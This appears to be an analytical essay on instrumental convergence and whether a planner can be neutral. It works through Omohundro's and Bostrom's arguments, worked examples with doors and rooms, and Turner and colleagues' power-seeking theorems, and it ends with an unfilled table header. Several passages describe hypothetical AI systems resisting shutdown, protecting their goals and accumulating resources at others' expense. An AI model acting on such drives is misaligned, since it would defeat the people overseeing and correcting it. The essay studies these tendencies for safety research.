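# Instrumental convergence and the idea of a neutral planner

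## What is a planner, and what would make it neutral?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same means are useful for a wide range of final goals. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to win chess tournaments have different goals, but both will do better if they stay alive, have money and keep their options open. The thesis comes from AI research, where two papers gave it its usual form. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea more cautiously and named it.

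A planner is commonly pictured as a neutral instrument. Somebody supplies a goal, the planner works out how to reach it, and any partiality in the result comes from the goal. The instrumental convergence thesis complicates this picture, because if most goals call for the same means, a good planner will keep recommending those means, whoever supplies the goal. Whether that makes the planner partial depends a good deal on the meaning of "neutral", and at least three meanings matter here.

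### Planners, goals and plans

A planner is a procedure that takes a goal from outside and a model of the world, and returns a plan. For example, a driver types an address into a route-finding app, and the app uses a map with travel times to return a list of turns. It would follow the same procedure for any other address.

The parts of this definition need pinning down. An outcome is a way the world might end up. A goal is a ranking of outcomes from best to worst or, where chance comes in, a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The model lists the outcomes that each course of action could lead to, with their probabilities. A plan is a course of action, and it can contain conditions ("if the bridge is closed, take the tunnel"). Write P(o | π) for the probability, according to the model, that plan π leads to outcome o, and U(o) for the utility of that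 outcome. The expected utility of the plan is then

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. An optimal planner returns a plan for which this number is as high as it can be. When nothing is uncertain and every plan costs the same, that comes down to finding the best outcome within reach and the steps that lead there. Real planners fall short of the optimum, and a planner is competent to the degree that its plans come close.

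An agent's final goals are the things it values for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it seeks because they help it reach a final goal. A goal can be both. In Bostrom's example, people generally seem to value survival for its own sake, while an artificial agent might not. The artificial agent would still often have an instrumental reason to survive, because it can usually do something to further its final goal if it is around in the future.

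Omohundro and Bostrom both write about agents, which act. A planner as defined here only returns a plan, and someone or something else may carry it out. This difference matters less for neutrality than it seems to, because a plan that begins "first, obtain as much money as possible" is already biased towards money before anyone acts on it.

### Keeping the planning apart from the goal

Can planning ability exist without goals of its own? Some writers on AI have proposed that agency can be separated into four components: goals, the capacity to act, awareness of the situation, and the capacity to plan. A householder with a leaking roof has all four. She wants the roof dry, owns a ladder, knows where the water comes in, and can work out what to do in which order. But people often divide these functions among themselves. A client describes a problem to an adviser, who proposes a course of action.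 A doctor examines a patient and provides a diagnosis and a treatment, supplying both the awareness and the plan, while the patient supplies the goal. An executor carries out a dead person's wishes, supplying everything except the goal.

On this proposal, a source of planning capacity is a function that takes a goal and a description of a choice, and returns an action that would serve the goal reasonably well. The function doesn't have to want anything to fit this definition. Human planning gives some support for this, since a person deciding where to put locks can do a good job of working out how a burglar would get into her house without wanting to burgle anything.

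A neutral planner may be conceivable but still hard to build, for two reasons. First, it might be hard to produce strong general planning ability without unintentionally producing some goal-directed machinery, which could then bias the plans towards its own ends. Developers could also add such ends deliberately. Second, awareness, goals and planning may be hard to separate. What is worth knowing depends on what one is trying to do, and an able planner will include steps for finding out more, so the three tend to become intertwined as they develop. Components that developed together will probably outperform components taken from different sources and combined, though it is hard to say by how much.

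A bias is different from an ulterior motive. Some friends would never suggest breaking the law when asked for advice. Their advice is biased, and the bias even looks like a value, but that doesn't mean they are steering the person who asked towards some end of their own.

Bostrom defends a related claim, the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he holds that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. He allows for some weak constraints. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can alter itself may not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a powerful system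 a chosen goal might be very hard in practice.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that for nearly every goal there could be a clever agent that has it. This is weaker than the claim that a particular clever agent has a goal one could take out and replace. A planner in the sense used here has a replaceable goal by definition, so it is the most favourable case for neutrality. If even this planner is partial, a system whose goals cannot be separated from the rest of it is unlikely to be any more neutral.

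### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

In a ten-minute talk in March 2008, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro described an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He said he did not care what the goal was, or whether the system was made of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He built his argument around a chess robot, asking what a sufficiently powerful system would do if all it cared about was chess.

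A chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it could then play no more games. It would try to improve its own algorithms, because an improvement would help it for its entire future. It would protect its utility function from change, because a later version with a different goal would pursue that goal instead. And it would try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal. None of this reasoning is specific to chess, which is how the argument extends from one robot to nearly all systems.

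Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and defined them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom objects that the word suggests a psychological tug that willpower can sometimes resist. He points out that nobody says a typical person has a drive to fill in a tax return, although filing taxes is useful for a great many of the goals people have. A later restatement, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), keeps the word but explains it as an instrumental subgoal that shows up in a wide variety of systems. The distinction matters for neutrality because a psychological drive would be part of the planner itself, whereas the planner works out an instrumental subgoal from the goal and world model it was given.

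The argument assumes that advanced systems will behave like the optimal planner described above, or close to it. Omohundro defends this with the expected utility theorem, a classic result from economics. He reads it as showing that an agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles, burning fuel, and never end up better off by his own standards. A self-improving system would look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them, as long as this did not take too many resources. Bostrom is less sure how far this pressure extends. He observes that a bookmaker could arrange a set of bets that an agent with incoherent beliefs is bound to lose, but that an agent who never meets such a bookmaker loses little by having those beliefs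 and may save itself some effort. That seems right, so optimality is a useful idealisation, but one cannot count on it in every system.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis combines a claim about usefulness with a prediction about behaviour. The claim is that attaining any of several instrumental values makes an agent more likely to reach its goal, across many different final goals and situations. From this he concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. An agent has to notice what is useful before it can pursue it, so Bostrom expects the prediction to hold better for more intelligent agents.

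He lists five such values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He attaches exceptions to most of them. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent that can't easily turn raw matter into something useful may find that gathering more isn't worth the effort, and a latecomer may find that rivals have already taken everything. He also argues that a modest goal may not stop an agent from acquiring resources. An agent that maximises expected utility and only wants to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, if it had nothing more useful to do.

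The LessWrong wiki entry *Instrumental convergence* limits the claim to a large majority of possible goals, with 90 per cent as a rough threshold, and explicitly not all of them. Somebody whose goal is to make paperclips without superconductors will not build superconductors, however useful they are to everybody else. The entry also compares a proposed means with the alternatives. A 20,000-dollar plane ticket to San Francisco is better than no ticket, but it has no place in the best plan if someone else sells one for 400 dollars. A convergent means must therefore belong to the best plan for most goals, not merely be useful. This is harder to establish for something specific, like mining with pickaxes, than for something general, like having more resources.

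Later mathematical work groups survival, resources and open options together as "power", the ability to reach a wide range of outcomes or do well at many different goals. Power in this sense need not be power over people, but it can become that because resources often belong to someone. In Omohundro's account, the chess robot has no built-in concern for whom it hurts in acquiring resources.

### The puzzle

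The following three statements each look reasonable. A neutral planner favours nothing before it is given a goal. A competent planner finds the best plan for whatever goal it is given. The best plans for most goals involve gaining power.

Suppose all three are true, and someone is about to give a competent planner a goal we have not seen. We can already predict that the planner will probably plan to gather resources and keep its options open. It therefore seems to favour something in advance, even though nobody gave it a preference for power and it only looks for the best way to reach its goal.

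In a town with a single bridge, a route-finding app sends most drivers across it because most destinations are on the far side. An engineer looking through the code would find no preference for bridges. But the people who live next to the bridge still get the traffic, and they could predict it without knowing where any particular driver was going. The engineer and the residents agree on the facts but use different standards of neutrality, both of which have a history outside the study of AI.

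### Three senses of neutrality

The most exact standard comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups decide. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, asked what sets majority voting apart from all other ways of choosing between two alternatives, x and y. Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, lays out the result in modern notation. Each voter i has a number Dᵢ, which is 1 for preferring x, −1 for preferring y and 0 for indifference. A voting rule f turns the list of numbers into a group decision, which is again 1, 0 or −1. May proved that majority voting is the only rule that meets four conditions: it always gives a definite result, it treats all voters alike, it responds positively when a voter moves towards an alternative, and it is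 neutral between the alternatives. Neutrality is the condition

f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ).

If every voter switches their vote between x and y, the result must switch too. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority for x fails this test. If x gets six votes and y gets four, y wins, because six is less than twice four. If every voter then switches, x has four votes and y has six, and y still wins, so the rule itself favours y.

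Neutrality is only one of May's four conditions, and a rule can satisfy it and still be poor in other ways. Hansen's example is a rule that declares a tie unless the voters are unanimous. It treats the options alike, but in a large group it would rarely decide anything.

The same idea applies to more than two alternatives. If we permute (reshuffle) the alternatives in the same way on every ballot, the winner must change by the same permutation. A planner resembles an election with a single voter, whose ballot is the goal. A planner is therefore neutral in the first sense, **relabelling neutrality**, if, whenever we permute the values that a goal gives to reachable outcomes and leave the world unchanged, the outcome that the planner brings about changes by the same permutation.

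The other two senses come from political philosophy, where philosophers debate whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. According to Richard Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good*, supporters of this ideal see it as extending the old principle of religious tolerance to every controversy about how it is worthwhile to live. Gerald Gaus remarks in *Liberal Neutrality* that most political philosophers seem to know whether they are for or against neutrality, but that there is considerable confusion about what it is.

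The main division is between what a state is trying to do and what results. A government might protect freedom of worship with no wish to help any church, yet churches that are good at recruiting would grow while others shrank. Its policy would be neutral in aim but not in effect. Joseph Raz, a critic of the ideal of neutrality, held that neutrality properly understood has to include effects. Will Kymlicka replied in 1989 that liberals had instead meant that the state must not justify its policies by ranking some ways of life above others, however those ways of life then fare. Arneson distinguishes neutrality of aim, of justification and of effect, and Tahzib (2019) defends an account on which state neutrality has all three dimensions.

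Applying this to planners gives two more senses of neutrality. A planner has **neutrality of aim** if it has no final goal of its own and favours nothing except as a means to the goal it was given. It has **neutrality of effect** if its choices, taken across goals, favour no option, resource or party over another. Neutrality of justification is not a separate sense here, because a planner does not answer to citizens and chooses plans only by how well they serve the goal.

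Neither May nor the political philosophers were writing about planners. This report applies their distinctions to planners, and the three terms are not Omohundro's or Bostrom's. The analogy is imperfect because a state owes its citizens fair treatment, while it is not obvious that a planner owes anything to the options in front of it. It may well owe something to the people its plans affect, so "party" belongs in the definition of neutrality of effect.

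### Two doors

A small example shows how the three senses differ. A planner faces two doors. Door A leads to outcome a, and door B leads to a room where the planner can choose outcome b, c or d. No chance is involved, and all four outcomes take the same effort to reach. The goal is a ranking of the four outcomes with no ties.

Four outcomes can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so there are 24 possible goals. Each outcome comes first in six of them, because the other three can then follow in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. The optimal planner takes the door that leads to the outcome ranked first.

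| Best outcome | Number of rankings | Door the optimal planner takes |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | A |
| b | 6 | B |
| c | 6 | B |
| d | 6 | B |

Over the 24 rankings, the planner reaches each outcome six times. It takes door B 18 times and door A six times. In this small world, door B is the option with more power because it leaves three outcomes open, while door A leaves only one.

The planner has relabelling neutrality. If the ranking is b, a, c, d, from best to worst, the planner takes door B and gets b. If a and b swap places in the ranking, it takes door A and gets a, so the outcome follows the swap. The same holds for any goal and any reshuffling. Let u be a goal, σ a reshuffling of the outcomes, and σu the relabelled goal, which gives outcome σ(o) the value that u gave o. If o is the best outcome under u, then σ(o) is the best under σu. The optimal planner brings about the best outcome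 in both cases, so the outcome it brings about moves from o to σ(o), as the definition requires. Such reshufflings of any one of the 24 rankings produce all the others, and mathematicians call the whole collection an orbit.

The proof uses the fact that all four outcomes are equally easy to reach. Suppose instead that reaching outcome c carries a penalty of 2 points, and the goal gives 10 points to c, 9 to b and none to the other two. The planner chooses b, since 9 is more than 10 minus 2. It still chooses b if the values of b and c are swapped, so relabelling neutrality fails, even though only the world has changed and the planner is the same. The example leaves out such penalties so that they cannot explain the lopsided count.

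The planner is also neutral in its aims. It takes door A when the goal ranks a first, and door B only when the goal ranks b, c or d first. Suppose a second planner favors door B for its own sake and secretly adds 1 point to anything behind it. If the goal gives a 10 points, b 9.5 points, and c and d nothing, the optimal planner takes door A. The second planner counts b as 10.5 and takes door B, which leaves whoever supplied the goal half a point worse off. The optimal planner has no ulterior motive of this kind, so it never causes such a loss. *Instrumental convergence* makes the same point with air travel. Everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, and it would be a mistake to conclude that they all have an independent urge to buy tickets.

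The optimal planner is not neutral in its effect on doors. Someone who owned door A and charged for its use would earn a third of what the owner of door B earned. There is no such imbalance between outcomes, so anyone claiming neutrality of effect has to specify what is being compared, as well as the goals and their weights. The three-to-one ratio comes from counting each of the 24 rankings once, and a planner that served only people who liked a best would never use door B.

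A planner can also be neutral in effect without being neutral in aim. A planner that kept a tally to make sure it used each door equally often would have a final goal of its own, a balanced tally, and would sometimes sacrifice the user's goal to it. To take each door in 12 rankings, it would have to go through door A at least six times when the best outcome was behind door B.

No planner in this world, however clever, can have relabelling neutrality and also treat the two doors evenly. Relabelling neutrality forces the planner to reach each outcome in the same number of rankings, because a reshuffling that turns a into b also turns every ranking in which the planner reaches a into a different ranking in which it reaches b, and the reverse reshuffling turns each of those back. With 24 rankings and four outcomes, the planner reaches each outcome in six rankings. Three of the outcomes are behind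 door B, so it must take door B in 18 of the 24 rankings. No reshuffling can exchange the doors as it exchanges outcomes, because door B has three outcomes behind it and the other door has only one.

The same thing happens in elections. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates, three from the Blue party and one from the Green party, and her first choice wins. This rule is neutral between the candidates in May's sense. Each candidate wins under six of the 24 possible rankings, but the parties' totals are unequal, with 18 wins for Blue and six for Green.

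## What do the power-seeking theorems prove about optimal plans?

Door B came out ahead in 18 of 24 rankings, but that world had only four outcomes, no chance events, and nothing to do after the second choice. Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about agents that act repeatedly in a world where chance plays a part and some steps are irreversible. Alexander Turner, a computer scientist then at Oregon State University, and four co-authors looked for a proof that would hold in worlds more like that. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) sets out a theory of what optimal plans have in common across goals. The main claim of the conference version (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options open. How strong this claim is depends on the paper's technical definitions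 of "power", "most" and "options".

### A model of repeated choice

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard model of decisions made in sequence. Such a process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. Those probabilities don't depend on how the planner reached the current state.

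A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and the planner collects that number at every time step it spends there. The planner weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1/2, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its value. When γ is close to 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as those at the next step.

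A policy is a plan that specifies an action for every state, including any the planner might reach through bad luck. The reward function serves as the goal, and the rule for the next state serves as the model of the world.

To see what a policy achieves, start it in a state s and add up the discounted time it can expect to spend in each state. The resulting list of numbers is the policy's discounted visit distribution, f. The value of the policy is then

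V(s, γ) = Σ f(s′) · R(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the highest value that any policy can reach from s. A policy affects the total only through its visit distribution, so the set of visit distributions available from s, written F(s), is an exact list of the planner's options there.

The two doors fit this model if we put a room behind door A too, with a single exit to outcome a, so that every outcome is two steps from the start. The seven states are then the start, room A, room B and the four outcomes, where the planner stays forever once it arrives. Under the policy "door B, then c" with γ = 1/2, the planner spends one unit of discounted time at the start, 1/2 in room B, and 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 in c. The policy's value is therefore R(start) + ½R(room B) + ½R(c).

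### A formula for power

Turner and colleagues begin with a view from philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value V*(s, γ) measures how well a planner in state s can do by one goal, so its average over many goals looks like a natural measure of power. They make two corrections to this average and call the result POWER, in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

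Here E stands for the average over some probability distribution of reward functions.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s now, which doesn't measure the planner's control over the future because the planner is already in s. The factor (1 − γ)/γ corrects for scale. As γ approaches 1, the total of future rewards grows without limit. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and average 1/2, the uncorrected average for room B is 7.25 at γ = 0.9 and 74.75 at γ = 0.99, although the room has the same three exits in both cases. Without R(s), the remaining weights γ, γ², γ³, … add up to γ/(1 − γ). The factor is one divided by that sum, so POWER is a weighted average of future rewards and stays on the same scale as the rewards.

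To work it out for the doors, draw each state's reward independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. From room A the planner can only go to a and stay there, so

V*(room A, γ) = R(room A) + (γ/(1 − γ)) · R(a).

Subtracting R(room A) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R(a), whose average is 1/2. From room B, the planner goes to whichever of b, c and d has the highest reward, so the same steps leave the largest of three random draws. The chance that all three draws fall below x is x³, so the largest has density 3x² and its average is the integral of 3x³ from 0 to 1, which is 3/4. Room A therefore has a POWER of 1/2 and room B has a POWER of 3/4, whatever the discount rate.

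The share of rankings in which the planner took door B is also 3/4, but that is a proportion of goals, whereas POWER is an average reward. Squaring every reward would leave the rankings, and therefore the share, unchanged, but it would lower the POWER of the two rooms to 1/3 and 3/5.

POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. If the only goal under consideration gives 1 to outcome a and 0 to everything else, room A has a POWER of 1 and room B has none. Even a state in which the planner is switched off for good has the highest possible POWER when the only goal is to be switched off. So a theorem that one state has more power than another must specify for which goals this is true, which is why the theorems use the word "most".

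### What "most" means

Like a ranking, a reward function has an orbit, the set of reward functions made by reassigning its numbers to the states. Turner and colleagues compare two options by counting the reward functions in an orbit for which each does better, ignoring ties. They say that one option does better for most goals if its count is at least as high as the other's in every orbit. They apply the same definition to distributions of reward functions, so they can also compare POWER for most distributions.

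This is weaker than "most" in ordinary English, because a tie in every orbit would satisfy it. The theorems therefore also say that if one option offers strictly more, the reverse claim is false, so in some orbits more goals favor the larger option than the smaller one. But the definition is more demanding than a statement about one average, since it has to hold in every orbit separately. A critic cannot get around it by proposing an unusual goal, because the result also holds in that goal's orbit.

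Each relabelled goal counts once, regardless of how likely anyone is to want it. The paper states this in a footnote. Whether such a count should carry any weight is a separate dispute.

### The two main results

Both results require one condition, which makes "more options" precise. State s has at least as many options as state s′ if F(s) contains a relabelled copy of F(s′). The relabelling swaps some states in pairs and leaves the others unchanged. It must turn every visit distribution available from s′ that is uniquely best for some goal into one available from s. In the doors example, swapping room A with room B and outcome a with outcome b turns the single route through room A into the route through room B to b. Room B still has two other routes.

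The first theorem is that if s has more options than s′ in this sense, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions of goals, at every discount rate.

The second theorem compares actions. If the routes open after one action contain a relabelled copy of the routes open after another, then at every discount rate the action with more routes is optimal for most goals and tends to lead to states with more POWER. The theorem requires that no third action lead to the states on either set of routes. The claim about POWER also requires that the planner be unable to return to the starting point after the action with fewer routes. The doors meet both conditions.

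The proof pairs up goals. Suppose that a goal u makes door A strictly better, and let φu be the goal after the swap of room A with room B and a with b. Write A(u) for the best value the planner can get through door A under goal u, and B(u) for the best through door B. Then

B(φu) ≥ A(u) > B(u) ≥ A(φu).

The first step holds because door B has a copy of everything behind door A, and each copy is worth as much under φu as its original is under u. The middle step is the assumption that u favours door A. The last step holds because each thing behind door A is worth as much under φu as its copy behind door B is under u, and that copy can't be worth more under u than the best thing behind door B. So if u favours door A, φu favours door B.

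For instance, let γ = 1/2 and let the goal give 2 to room A, 10 to a, 1 to room B, 4 to b, 7 to c and nothing to d. The reward at the start is the same either way, so we can leave it out. Door A is then worth ½ · 2 + ½ · 10 = 6, and the best plan through door B is worth ½ · 1 + ½ · 7 = 4. After the swap, door A is worth ½ · 1 + ½ · 4 = 2.5 and door B is worth ½ · 2 + ½ · 10 = 6.

Doing the same swap twice restores the original goal, so no two goals share a partner. Every goal that favours door A therefore has its own partner that favours door B, which means at least as many goals favour door B as door A. The number favouring door B can be much larger, because some goals favour it both before and after the swap. For example, if the goal above gave 20 to c instead of 7, it would favour door B whether or not a and b were swapped.

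The argument assumes that the planner responds to the rewards and ignores the names of the states. It doesn't assume that the planner likes having options or power. This assumption is close to relabelling neutrality but somewhat weaker, since only the swap that carries one set of routes into the other has to work, and the rest of the world can be asymmetric.

The size of the majority depends on how far ahead the planner looks. At γ = 0 it considers only the next step, so it compares the rewards of the two rooms and, if rewards are independent and uniform, takes each door for half of goals. At γ = 1/2 it takes door A for 32.5 per cent of goals, and this share falls towards 25 per cent as γ approaches 1. The theorem guarantees only that the planner never takes door A for more than half of goals.

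### Two rooms and an off switch

Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with a world of eight states. From the start, the planner can enter the left-hand room, enter the right-hand room or shut down. Shutdown is a single state that the planner can't leave. Each room has an entrance, an upper corner and a lower corner. In the right-hand room, the planner can stay in either corner or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower corner but must return there immediately after each visit to the upper one.

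With independent uniform rewards, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, because the planner can collect only that state's reward. The lower corner of the right-hand room has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The lower corner of the left-hand room has a POWER between these, (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. The planner can be in the upper corner of that room only every other step, even if the reward there is higher.

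Going right beats going left for most goals at every discount rate. We can see why by exchanging each state in the left-hand room for its mirror image on the right. Everything the planner can do on the left has a match on the right, where it can also stay in the upper corner.

The second theorem does not apply to shutdown. The planner reaches shutdown in one step and stays there, whereas to reach either room it must first pass through an entrance where it cannot stop, and no swap of states can turn the first kind of path into the second. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) overlooks this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, where he says the theorem entails that going left beats shutting down for most goals at any discount rate. An orbit of eight goals shows that this is false. Each goal gives one of the eight states a reward of 0 and the other seven a reward of 1. If the 0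 is on the entrance or the lower corner of the left-hand room, then shutting down is optimal and going left is not, for every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. If it is on the shutdown state, going left is optimal and shutting down is not. In the other five cases both are optimal, so shutting down is strictly better than going left for two of the goals and strictly worse for only one.

The paper's own result about shutdown is for planners that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future, which it treats as the case γ = 1. Anything that lasts only a finite number of steps doesn't affect this average, so only where the planner ends up matters. In the eight-state world, the planner can stay for ever in four states: shutdown, the lower left corner and the two corners on the right. The matching is easy here because shutdown can trade places with any of the other three. Turner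 and colleagues prove that for any one such state, most goals make it optimal to end up somewhere else, as long as the planner can reach another.

This means little for an ordinary resting place, since a robot may pass through the middle of a room many times even if few goals would have it stay there forever. But shutdown has no way out, so a planner whose goal is to end up elsewhere must never enter it, and most goals therefore favour avoiding it. The paper applies the same reasoning to Pac-Man, the video game in which a player in a maze avoids ghosts. If the usual score is replaced by any set of rewards for the game's final states, then for most ways of reassigning those rewards among the states, it is best not to die immediately.

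More POWER does not always mean a better move. An appendix to the paper describes a small environment where one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the second move is optimal twice as often. This happens because a powerful state can be a detour. A big airport has flights to more places than the local railway station, but a person going to the next town has no reason to start at the airport. The theorems are therefore not true by definition, since POWER is not just a measure of what optimal plans go for. In the long-run case, POWER and optimality are sure to rank two choices the same way if the choices lead to separate sets of final destinations and one set contains a copy of the other.

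### How large the majority is

A guarantee of at least half is modest, since the true share in the two-door world was three-quarters. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), a follow-up that also covers many decision procedures that do not optimise, explains the difference. If door B leads to one copy of door A's options, each goal that favours door A has one partner goal that favours door B. If there are three copies, each such goal has three partners.

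| Goal | a | b | c | d | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | A |
| a and b swapped | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 | B |
| a and c swapped | 3 | 6 | 10 | 1 | B |
| a and d swapped | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | B |

The three partners are different goals because each has a different top outcome. Two goals that favour door A cannot share a partner, because you can identify the swap from the partner's top outcome and undo it to recover a single original goal. The six rankings that favour door A therefore guarantee at least 3 × 6 = 18 that favour door B, which is exactly the number counted earlier.

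If the larger set of options contains n suitable copies of the smaller, at least n goals favour the larger set for every one that favours the smaller. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in every orbit therefore favour the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli show this for a simplified Pac-Man that can end in death, an apple or a cherry. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, two make death the best and four make it best to survive. The eight-state world has three resting places besides shutdown, so a planner that maximises average reward does best to avoid shutdown for at least three-quarters of the goals in every orbit. The actual share can be higher. With independent uniform rewards, shutdown is best for about 23.5 per cent of goals, below the 25 per cent limit, because moving back and forth between the two left-hand corners sometimes beats every resting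 place.

The bound for shutdown again applies to average reward. With γ = 1/2, door B's share was only 67.5 per cent, although it leads to three of the four outcomes. The share is below three-quarters because a planner that discounts the future also counts the reward in the rooms it passes through, and there is only one room behind each door.

For a planner that cares only about where it ends up, the bound grows quickly with the size of the world. If one move leads to a single ending and another to 999, at least 99.9 per cent of the reward functions in every orbit favour the second. Turner and Tadepalli use the same reasoning to guess that, in the full game of Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately. Turner's post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* suggests that the bound could explain why it is so hard to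 write down a worthwhile goal that does not give an optimal agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

He has since become much more doubtful about what this implies for trained AI systems. In a note added in May 2023, he calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His reasons are that rewards in training are not goals and that real policies are not optimal. The second objection still applies to a planner that is given its goal from outside, though the first does not.

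### Where the proofs stop

The proofs cover finite worlds that the planner can observe completely, goals that reward states, plans that are strictly optimal, and environments with the right symmetries. Turner and colleagues say that the symmetries needed for the results at every discount rate are hard to satisfy, and that irregular randomness can also break those needed for the long-run results. They expect the main conclusions to carry over to less tidy worlds, but do not claim to have proved this.

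The step that has attracted the most attention is unproved. Towards the end of the paper, Turner and colleagues imagine a real-world intelligent agent whose designers want to turn it off. They write that an agent maximising average reward would generally prevent this if it could. They conjecture that for discount rates close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment.

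The two-door result partly extends to money. Suppose door B leads to a room with enough money to buy any one of b, c and d, and door A leads to a room with no money and one free item, a. This has the same structure as the two-door world, so for most goals the optimal planner takes the money. But the example assumes that the money takes no extra effort to collect and that nobody else wants it. If collecting it takes extra time, the routes through the two rooms no longer match step by step. If the money only helps the planner get things it could reach anyway, collecting it may be a detour.

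The model also contains no other agents for the planner to harm. A Markov decision process has one decision-maker, and other people can appear only as part of the rule that determines the next state. POWER measures how well placed the planner is to pursue goals, regardless of how well placed others are. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal account yet of whether seeking POWER tends to leave other agents with less of it, or under what conditions.

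Thorstad makes this gap one of his main objections. He says the paper moves from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources without extended argument, and that an agent could seek POWER in the formal sense in order to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. This reading of the formula is correct, whether or not his ordering of left and shutdown is, but it doesn't show that the conjecture is false. Where resources are scarce and already belong to people, a planner that takes them will often leave someone else with fewer options, but proving this would require a model that includes those people.

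## Does the tendency come from competence?

In the two-door world, a bad planner can tend towards power as much as a good one. A planner that always brings about the worst outcome goes through door B exactly as often as one that always brings about the best. The theorems about optimal policies concern perfect planners. Turner and colleagues chose such policies as a formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents", and Bostrom expected his prediction to hold better for more intelligent agents, so readers might expect worse planners to show less of the tendency.

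Turner and Tadepalli concluded that a decision procedure can be suboptimal and still produce the tendency, as long as changing its goal, or some other setting, can redirect its choice. They call such a procedure retargetable.

### Retargetability

Let θ stand for the setting of a decision procedure. For a planner, θ is the goal. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure ends up with an outcome in set A when its setting is θ. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a single reshuffling φ such that, for every setting θ,

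if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ).

So whenever a setting favours A, the reshuffled setting favours B. A procedure is n-fold retargetable if n different reshufflings do this, the procedure accepts every reshuffled setting, and no two different reshufflings turn settings that favour A into the same setting. Turner and Tadepalli prove that in every orbit, at least n settings then favour B for each one that favours A. They pair goals as before, but without assuming that the planner optimises.

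The setting need not be a goal. In one example, a dial numbered 1 to 6 controls Pac-Man, who dies if the dial is at 1 and survives otherwise. Pac-Man survives at five of the six settings, and swapping 1 with any other number turns the fatal setting into a safe one, although nothing in the procedure represents a goal.

An appendix to the paper covers a range of decision rules:

- choosing the option with the highest expected utility, or the one with the lowest;
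- satisficing, which means choosing at random among the options that are good enough;
- noisy choice, in which better options are more likely but not certain (the "Boltzmann" rule);
- quantilising, which means choosing at random from, say, the best tenth of the options;
- drawing a few options at random and taking the best of them.

The result extends to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, if the larger set contains copies of the smaller one and the reshufflings leave the full list of options unchanged. It also covers choosing an outcome completely at random. It does not cover a "stubborn" rule that always picks from the smaller set, because no change of setting affects that rule.

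Retargetability is a weaker property than relabelling neutrality. A planner that always takes door B is retargetable from door A to door B, because none of its settings favour door A, so there is nothing to redirect. The planner that secretly adds a point to everything behind door B is also retargetable. The theorem therefore sets a minimum for the tendency, but it can't distinguish a planner that ends up with power from one that favours power for its own sake.

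### Good and bad planners behind the same door

A planner with relabelling neutrality that leaves nothing to chance must take door B for 18 of the 24 rankings, as the two-door example showed. The same share holds on average for planners that choose partly by chance. Write p(o | u) for the probability that the planner brings about outcome o when its goal is u. The planner has relabelling neutrality if

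p(σ(o) | σu) = p(o | u)

for every reshuffling σ of the four outcomes. Reshuffling all 24 rankings only changes their order, so the probabilities of reaching an outcome, added up over the rankings, come to the same total for all four outcomes. Each total is 6, which gives door B an average chance of 18/24, or 75 per cent. Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the planner gets what the goal ranks first.

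| Rule | Reaches the top-ranked outcome | Average chance of door B | Rankings where B is likelier | Rankings where A is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
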